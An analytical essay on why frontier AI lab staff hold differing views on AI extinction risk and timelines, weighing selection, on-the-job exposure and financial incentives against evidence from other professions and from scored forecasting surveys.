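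Hubinger was worried about this problem before he joined Anthropic. He had worked at MIRI, and in 2019 he co-wrote a paper on how training could produce a system with goals of its own. His work at Anthropic may since have given him new reasons to worry. Both selection and evidence from the job could explain his concern, and they are hard to separate because there is no published record of exactly how worried he was in 2019.

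Several other lab employees supported Coxon that week. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, as saying that such worries were common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to prevent this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know what probability to give extinction.

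Such statements are weak evidence of how views differ between roles, because people in different roles have different reasons to speak. A safety researcher who warns about extinction is talking about the subject of their job, while a pretraining engineer who does so is criticising their own work. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, according to The Irish Times. If this fear is stronger among engineers, they will seem less worried than they are. Samuel Marks's impression that senior employees worry more is also weak evidence, because he leads research on supervising highly capable models and the senior colleagues he knows best may well work on safety too.

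Several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass deaths. Some responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", and argued that talk of extinction rests on hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian-language account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail.

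The account doesn't give the jobs of the people laughing, so they may not have been capabilities staff. It names two of them. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026, said people joked partly because the warnings were old, and that staff hadn't woken up the previous week thinking that AI would kill everyone. His explanation doesn't imply that the danger is small. If Jain is right, many staff had settled their views on extinction long before Coxon resigned, and some had decided they didn't believe in it.

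### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development is the only source that covers many people in both roles. Its signatories warned that AI's ability to improve AI might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. But they did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

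Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google figure is probably too high for Google DeepMind, because the signatories include staff from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind. The differences between companies may partly reflect how safe people felt signing. Anthropic endorsed the petition and its chief executive signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of publication that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders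 just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 people at Meta who signed therefore disagreed with their chief executive, unlike most signatories at Anthropic.

No official breakdown of the signatories by role seems to exist. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from 28 July with 1,134 signatories, 867 of whom gave their names. About 40 of those have titles that mention safety, alignment or something similar, and about 25 have titles that mention pretraining, reinforcement learning or other training work. Most of the rest wrote only "Member of Technical Staff" or the name of their company.

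Capabilities teams are probably much larger than safety teams so, going by these counts, safety staff seem to have been more likely to sign. If the labs had 500 safety staff and 5,000 people working on training, 40 signatures from safety staff would be 8% of them, and 25 from training staff would be 0.5%. But titles are a very unreliable guide to who does what. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed as "Member of Technical Staff", and so did Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Coxon and Leike gave no title. Safety researchers may also be more willing to mention their specialty, because it lends weight to their signature.

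Even a reliable difference in signing rates would not show that safety and capabilities staff estimate the risk differently. If progress slowed, safety researchers would gain time for their own work, while engineers would face delays to the models they are building. Two people who are equally worried could therefore make different decisions about signing.

### Worried engineers and hopeful safety researchers

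Some capabilities staff are alarmed. In a comment on the petition, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now somewhat wished they were harder to find. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted a few hours before Coxon's resignation that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

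Joseph gave the most informative reason. He wrote that AI models do more of his team's work each month, including writing infrastructure, designing experiments and analysing results, and that this had significantly sped up the team's progress. He didn't know where the acceleration would stop, and thought it prudent to be able to slow down. This evidence comes from his own job and mainly concerns speed. He said that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society", which is much milder than Hubinger's estimate and fits the idea that people learn more about timelines than about catastrophe from capabilities work.

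Clark and Penington describe changes of mind that happened on the job, which selection into the role can't explain. But we can't tell how typical these changes are, because engineers whose views haven't changed have little reason to post about it. Some people also join pretraining teams because they think a careful company should have the best models, so a capabilities job doesn't mean that someone was unconcerned about AI risk when they took it.

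Hopeful safety researchers matter just as much to the comparison. Zachary Kenton leads a team at Google that develops ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. He signed the petition to gain time for research, but called oversight "a tractable problem". Leike made a fuller case for optimism in December 2022, when he was leading alignment work at OpenAI. He argued that people could supervise AI systems that did alignment research, because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that researchers only needed to build a system good enough to help align its successors. He left 17 months later because of the company's priorities, and did not say that the technical problem had become hopeless.

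Kenton and Leike were both concerned enough to make safety their job, so their optimism reflects how solvable they consider the problem more than how much they think is at stake. Selection could produce this combination of concern and optimism, as Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind suggests. The job could also produce it, because safety researchers see their methods succeed in tests. Or the optimism could be motivated, because the head of an oversight team has a personal interest in oversight being possible.

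People who work on AI safety don't necessarily worry about extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. She objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and has compared predictions of extinction to religious arguments, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Safety engineers traditionally study specific ways in which a system can fail, whereas many alignment researchers study systems that nobody has built yet. If a survey put both in one "safety" group, the group's average answer would depend partly on how many of each the lab had hired.

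## How other fields have separated the same explanations

Researchers have tried to find out why members of several other professions differ from outsiders in their opinions or behaviour. Some had data that nobody has on frontier-lab staff, such as repeated measurements of the same people or records of how people used their own money.

### Economics students

Introductory economics usually assumes that people pursue their own interests. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) tested whether studying this makes students more selfish. Students played a one-off prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $3 and the other earned nothing. Economics majors defected 60% of the time, and other students 39%.

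To see whether the courses caused the gap, Frank and colleagues compared younger students with older ones. When players couldn't promise each other to cooperate, first- and second-year economics majors defected 74% of the time, against 54% for other students. In the later years the figures were 70% and 40%. If the older students had once resembled the younger ones, 20 points of the final 30-point gap existed early on, and the other 10 emerged mainly because other students became more cooperative while economics majors barely changed. Frank and colleagues called their evidence that training had an effect "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that the groups differed. The early 20 points may not all be due to selection, since some of the younger majors had presumably already taken economics courses.

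They also asked students in two economics courses and an astronomy course, in September and December, whether they would return a stranger's lost $100 or report a billing error in their favour. The share of students whose answers became less honest was highest in the economics course that stressed the prisoner's dilemma and lowest in astronomy. The survey followed the same students, but it recorded only what they said they would do. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, urged researchers to watch what economists do instead. They left envelopes of cash in classrooms and concluded from the number returned that economics students were, if anything, less selfish. But they couldn't tell who had picked up each envelope.

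Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, had much better data. Every semester the University of Zurich asked each student whether to add a few francs to the tuition fee for a fund that lent to needy students, and for another that supported foreign students. The authors had the decisions of 28,586 students over five semesters. These are the shares who gave to at least one fund:

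| Stage | Economics and business students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage, about two years | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |

When Frey and Meier compared each student only with their own earlier decisions, they found no sign that economics training reduced giving, though this analysis could use only the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. The large apparent effect of economics courses in the last two rows may arise because the students who passed the exams to enter the main stage were less generous all along. The gap in giving existed before the first lecture, and almost all of it came from future business students. In the basic stage, before the two groups separated, 61% of those who later chose business gave to a fund, compared with 73% of those who later chose economics proper.

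Anyone who compares a lab's junior and senior staff, as Marks did informally, could make the same mistake.

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington, where students were asked each term whether they wanted to give $3 to an activist group or to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. Bauman (2011), in *The Dismal Education*, reports that about 5% of economics majors gave to the activist group in a given term, against 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%. Economics courses didn't significantly change giving among economics majors, but they reduced it among students who took a course and then majored in something else. Bauman suggests that the majors had either become less inclined to give in high school or been that way from birth ("born guilty").

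So a course mostly changed people who did not make its subject their career. Similarly, at the Harvard event on AI risk, newcomers raised their estimates far more than people who already knew the subject. If lab jobs work this way, studying only long-serving staff could understate how much the experience would change an undecided visitor.

It is still unclear whether studying economics makes students more selfish or whether the subject attracts students who already are. Girardi and his colleagues surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester in which some took intermediate microeconomics and others took nutrition (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The economics students began with a much more favourable view of markets and were slightly less generous, but the two groups changed by similar amounts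 during the course. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025, *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*), however, followed more than 900 business and economics students and found that they became less prosocial than a comparable control group, with younger students changing more.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing preferences with beliefs. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics students*, surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada. First-years in economics and business already reported less concern than other first-years for people with less money than themselves, and the difference was no larger among older students. First-years in all subjects gave similar answers when asked whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work, but among older students, those in economics and business were more likely to agree. The study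 compared different people at one time, so exams could have distorted its results, as they did in a simple reading of the Zurich figures. Still, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, had also argued that training encourages the belief that others are selfish, though they conceded that the evidence on how economists behave was ambiguous.

Timelines and risk estimates are beliefs about the world, so the strong evidence of selection on generosity may not carry over to them. The Granada result suggests that a workplace could teach such beliefs even if it has little effect on values. It also shows that beliefs learned at work need not be true. The claim about unemployment benefits comes from standard textbooks, but Espín and colleagues point out that more advanced research gives a much more complicated answer.

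Another difference is that the economics curriculum changes slowly, while published AI researchers moved their 50% date by 13 years in about 15 months. If a lab employee's timeline shortens in the first year of the job, some or all of that change would probably have happened in a job outside the lab too. A before-and-after comparison at a lab would therefore need a control group of outsiders, like the nutrition students in Massachusetts, surveyed over the same months.

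### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers. In a survey of 802 people in 2011 and 2012, mostly philosophy graduate students and PhDs, 73% of the specialists in religion were theists, compared with 24% of the rest. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion how upbringing, education and similar influences had affected their work.

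Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes her figures on changes of mind. Seventeen respondents (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had met philosophical objections to theism, and thirteen (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. The changes lowered the number of believers by only four, out of about 139 respondents (inferred from the percentages).

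Rasmussen notes that most respondents began as theists, so more of them could lose their faith than gain one. Suppose about 100 of the 139 are believers now, roughly the share in the larger survey. Then about 104 began as believers and 35 as non-believers, and 16% of the original believers changed their minds, compared with 37% of the original non-believers. But converts have a new reason to take up philosophy of religion, and believers who lose their faith may move to another branch of philosophy and never receive the survey. Both effects would make the arguments look more favourable to religion than they are.

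Selection into the specialty best explains the 49-point gap, because most of these philosophers believed before they specialised, and later changes of mind in each direction nearly cancelled out. We still can't rule out that specialising had an effect. If other philosophers lose their faith more often, working among fellow believers may have protected the specialists from doubt.

AI safety resembles philosophy of religion in two ways: people who find the subject unimportant rarely choose it, and nobody can observe the outcome that would settle the argument. So agreement among safety practitioners that the risk is serious is weak evidence that the arguments persuade neutral readers. But an unchanged opinion is easier to justify in philosophy of religion, because the main arguments about God have changed little during any living philosopher's career, while a safety researcher hired in 2019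 has since seen several generations of new models. De Cruz concludes that irrelevant influences affect philosophers' views and, tentatively, that this should worry us.

### Employers and hazardous substances

Toxicologists in industry and at universities have similar training and read the same journals. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and members of the public. Industry toxicologists tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities or in government did. The profession was also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. AI researchers face a similar problem when they use tests of current models to judge future ones. Employers may influence opinion most where the data leave such a gap.

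Barke and Jenkins-Smith, in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and waste. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. This held whatever their field, but life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. Researchers who surveyed AI researchers without accounting for discipline could mistake a difference in training for an effect of the employer.

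Neither survey shows why people's opinions vary with their employer. A chemical company may hire people who are relaxed about chemicals, reward them for being relaxed, or show them safety precautions that outsiders never see. In both fields, people who worked closer to the industry tended to worry less, and O'Donovan and colleagues found some signs of the same pattern among AI researchers at companies. Frontier labs seem to differ, because many of their staff have publicly expressed alarm. Ordinary commercial incentives don't explain this well, but it might be because the labs' founders and recruits were already worried.

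Nuclear waste is a closer comparison with AI catastrophe than toxicology is, because a repository must work for thousands of years and today's scientists won't see whether it does. Toxicologists can sometimes check a forecast against the health of exposed workers.

### What people do with their own money

After the American housing market collapsed, many people suspected that bankers had known the mortgages they packaged and sold were bad. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning loans into tradable securities, with those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housing and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes or put off buying in 2004–2006. On average, the securitisation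 managers did neither, and some groups of them bought especially aggressively.

The managers seem to have believed in the market they were selling, so deliberate deception is a poor explanation of their behaviour. Their beliefs could still have been self-serving, like those of the students who played plaintiff and defendant. The study is also evidence against assuming that insiders know best, since people who handled mortgages every day showed no more foresight than lawyers.

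Similar evidence from lab staff would be harder to interpret. House prices fell within a few years, so the managers' purchases turned out to be mistakes. Nobody can profit from a correct forecast of human extinction. Someone who expects extinction might stop saving for retirement, but so might someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. Staff who sell their Anthropic shares in 2027 may doubt the company's prospects, or may just want to diversify their savings. Financial choices can be better evidence of people's AI timelines than of their risk estimates.

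Cowgill and Zitzewitz, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, where employees bet on questions about their employer's business. The market forecasts were better than those of the companies' experts, with mean squared error up to 25% lower. Google's markets were too optimistic about Google, but such errors generally shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against them.

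An earlier study of Google's internal prediction markets, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found some evidence for all three explanations. New employees tended to trade optimistically, which suggests that optimists had joined or that novelty had impressed them, rather than that years at the company had made them hopeful. The optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose, when staff were also becoming richer. People who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, as they would if they shared information or moods. But Google's traders soon learned whether they had been right, and lab staff can't check a forecast of catastrophe that quickly.

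### Who pays for the study

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, examined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

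Company-sponsored drug studies did no worse than others on standard checks of method, and did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So sloppy or falsified trials probably don't explain why sponsored studies favor the sponsor's drug more often. A company can still get a good result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak rival or choosing the measure on which it does best, and it can leave a disappointing result unpublished. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, which would be a selection effect. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, which a better drug wouldn't explain.

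This suggests looking for the influence of money on AI research in the choice of questions and the wording of conclusions, whether a lab is testing its own model or a donor is paying for work on extinction. Honest researchers using sound methods could still produce a slanted body of evidence. But the Cochrane reviewers could compare hundreds of trials of treatments whose sponsors all wanted the same answer. AI research has few comparable pairs of studies, and it isn't clear which risk estimate a lab would want. It is clearer that safety donors have an interest in a high estimate, but no trial can show how much, if at all, the studies they fund overstate the danger.

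## Whose forecasts have come true

If working at a frontier lab gives people knowledge that others lack, lab staff should predict AI progress more accurately than outsiders. Nobody appears to have published forecasting scores by employer, so we can't check this directly. Researchers have scored mixed groups of experts, professional forecasters and enthusiasts, and people who expected fast progress have often predicted AI's capabilities well but its effects on the world less well. Several bold predictions by lab leaders have also failed.

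### Scoring a forecast

One common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. If a forecaster gave an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

Suppose Ana and Ben each predict whether AI will reach four milestones within a year. Ana expects AI to progress quickly at everything and gives each milestone 80%. Ben has studied the milestones and gives them 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%. If all four arrive, Ana scores 0.2² = 0.04, and Ben scores (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.64)/4 = 0.275. Slower years would give different results:

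| Milestones that arrive | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.04 | 0.275 |
| Only the first two | 0.34 | 0.075 |
| Only the first | 0.49 | 0.175 |

Ana wins by a wide margin in the fast year, although she couldn't tell an easy milestone from a hard one. A good score from a period of rapid progress may therefore reflect knowledge or just a habit of expecting rapid progress.

### Forecasts for 2025

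Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. These views resembled those of many safety practitioners.

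| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
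| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how far the scores rose in a year. People were much less accurate about revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and public concern, which they overestimated threefold. They were also overconfident about revenue. Of the 111 people who gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, only 58% were right.

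Forecasts on two of these questions suggest how much inside knowledge might help. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. An OpenAI employee who already knew o3's score would therefore have had an advantage, but only until the announcement. The employee might also have started from a score that was slightly too high, since Epoch AI measured o3 at closer to 19%.

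Lab staff could also have known that the revenue figure in the survey was out of date. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated from growth of two to three times a year, and tripling the correct figure gives a forecast of $19.2 billion, which would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which staff couldn't have learned from up-to-date accounts.

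The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. These questions were the closest in the survey to AI risk, but three are too few to judge the forecasters.

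Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It didn't publish a comparison by employer or by level of concern.

### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament on global threats, in which experts and superforecasters argued for months without converging, has also produced results. By September 2025 researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The percentages are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

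| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four questions depended heavily on how fast language models would improve, so someone who was right about that would have done well on all of them. The evidence therefore probably favours the experts by a ratio much closer to 2 or 3 to 1 than to the figure of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent.

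In the same tournament, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

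The institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, has also underestimated AI, though its questions have not formally resolved. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were about three problems apart.

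In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest programming task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had happened within 18 days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters now expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, although their 2022 counterparts had been the most sceptical about AI.

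The panel has about 20 members at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, but nobody has published their accuracy separately or ranked the panelists.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked published researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks. By February 2023 AI had publicly done about ten of them, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. Some of the judgements about which tasks it had done were debatable, and the plausible range was 7 to 15. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in robotics and games. The median researcher expected AI to need ten years to write simple Python code and five and a half to fold laundry as well as a person, but AI wrote the code first.

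The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast, so a general belief in faster progress would have made their forecasts worse in this period. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave every task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers had a good idea of how many milestones would be reached, but little success in predicting which ones.

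The 2022 survey did worse. Its respondents expected to wait years for AI that could write a good high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert who could search the web. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after the survey closed and GPT-4 a few months later, and between them the two could do both tasks. Before then, researchers had mostly been moving their forecasts later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with later ones, and finds that 15 had moved to a later date and three to an earlier one.

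No one can yet score forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task, but the revisions are informative. In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, and by December 2024 that had fallen to 18 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Eight years had passed, so the expected date moved about 19 years earlier, though the later forecast could still be wrong. Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents in 2023 put the date 17 years away when asked for a year and 34 years away when asked for a probability.

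### Insiders who were wrong

In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In Anthropic's November 2025 poll, no heavy user thought the company's model could replace an entry-level colleague, which suggests that AI had not reached that level.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the first part had come true inside Anthropic, but his original forecast wasn't limited to Anthropic. The company uses AI for programming more than almost any other, and other firms were presumably well behind. Amodei was wrong about the date, but anyone who thought in March 2025 that AI would never write most of the code at a large company was more wrong.

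AI's effect on jobs has been harder to predict than its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google and taught in Toronto, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much besides read scans. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. His prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 could still come true until the end of 2027.

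Working closely with a benchmark doesn't prevent mistakes either. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, and the analyst who wrote up the 2025 survey for Epoch AI wrongly predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by December. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

We can't calculate a success rate for insiders from these examples, because people repeat bold predictions that failed and forget cautious ones that came true, and nobody has compiled a full list of either. Chief executives may also state earlier dates than they believe, so their public claims are poor evidence of how accurately ordinary researchers at their companies forecast.

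### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Accurate forecasts of benchmarks tell us little about estimates of catastrophe. For a disaster caused by powerful AI before 2100, the estimate is roughly:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

A good record on AI progress is evidence about the first factor. In the 2023 project that paired sceptics with concerned experts, both sides put that factor at about 90%. The sceptics' final risk estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% therefore imply values of about 0.13% and 22% for the second factor. If a sceptic accepted that the concerned group had been right about every benchmark, and raised the first factor from 90% to 100%, her risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%.

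Accuracy on one question carries over to another only when the same thing affects whether people get both right. Overconfidence might be one such cause, because a person who is too quick to say 95% about benchmarks will probably be too quick to say it about disasters. The speed of progress also matters to both if fast progress leaves too little time for safety research. But someone can forecast benchmarks perfectly and still misjudge whether engineers will control the resulting systems or whether governments will step in. Benchmark scores may not even settle disagreements about timelines. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades mainly because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it, so the 2025 scores can't disprove his forecast.

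In the only direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI, and found that every correlation was close to zero. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so the test might have missed a link between skill at forecasting AI and worry about its risks. The people who expected fast AI progress may also have been right for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

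More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the result will favour the experts on timelines by 9 to 1. Catastrophe questions will be much less useful. If one person gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1%, they give 99% and 99.9% to there being none, so a period without one should barely change how much we trust either of them.

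## What evidence could separate the three explanations

Scoring forecasts can show whether lab staff know more than outsiders about the speed of progress, but not where their views came from. To learn that, researchers would need to know what the same people believed before, during and after working at a lab, because exposure, selection and incentives predict different changes over that time.

| What to measure | Exposure | Selection | Incentives |
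|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before joining | Like those of similar researchers who never join | Already close to those of current staff | Like those of similar researchers, until an offer arrives |
| Change with time in the job | Towards colleagues' views, mostly early on or when models improve | No more than among outsiders, though the staff average moves as doubters leave | Grows with the value of the person's shares |
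| First access to a new model | Larger than among colleagues still waiting for access | No difference | No difference, since both groups own shares |
| Vesting and share sales | No change | No change of mind, though some people leave once their shares vest | Views drift back, or people speak more freely |
| Views after leaving | Stay where the job put them, at least for a while | Stay where they were before the job | Drift back once the person has sold their shares |
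| Named and anonymous answers | Same | Same | Differ, if rewards affect what people say |

Several rows are ambiguous on their own. Someone who keeps the same view after leaving a lab could have learned it there or already held it, and we could only know which from a record of their views before the job. Every row needs a comparison with outsiders, because published researchers changed their forecasts by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The predictions about shares apply mainly to timelines, because it isn't clear which risk estimate benefits shareholders.

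### Following the same people

The most direct design is to ask every lab applicant for an AI timeline and a risk estimate, then ask again each year, whether or not they were hired or have since left. Researchers could compare how recruits' answers changed with how rejected applicants' answers changed over the same period. An outside body would have to collect the answers and keep them from recruiters, or applicants would say what they thought the lab wanted to hear.

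The main threat to a panel study is that people stop answering. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. The date by which the group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the shift could have been chance. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply. They made up 29% of those who didn't reply and 14% of those who did. This matters because in the main 2019 survey, researchers with Asian degrees gave timelines about half as long as those with North American ones.

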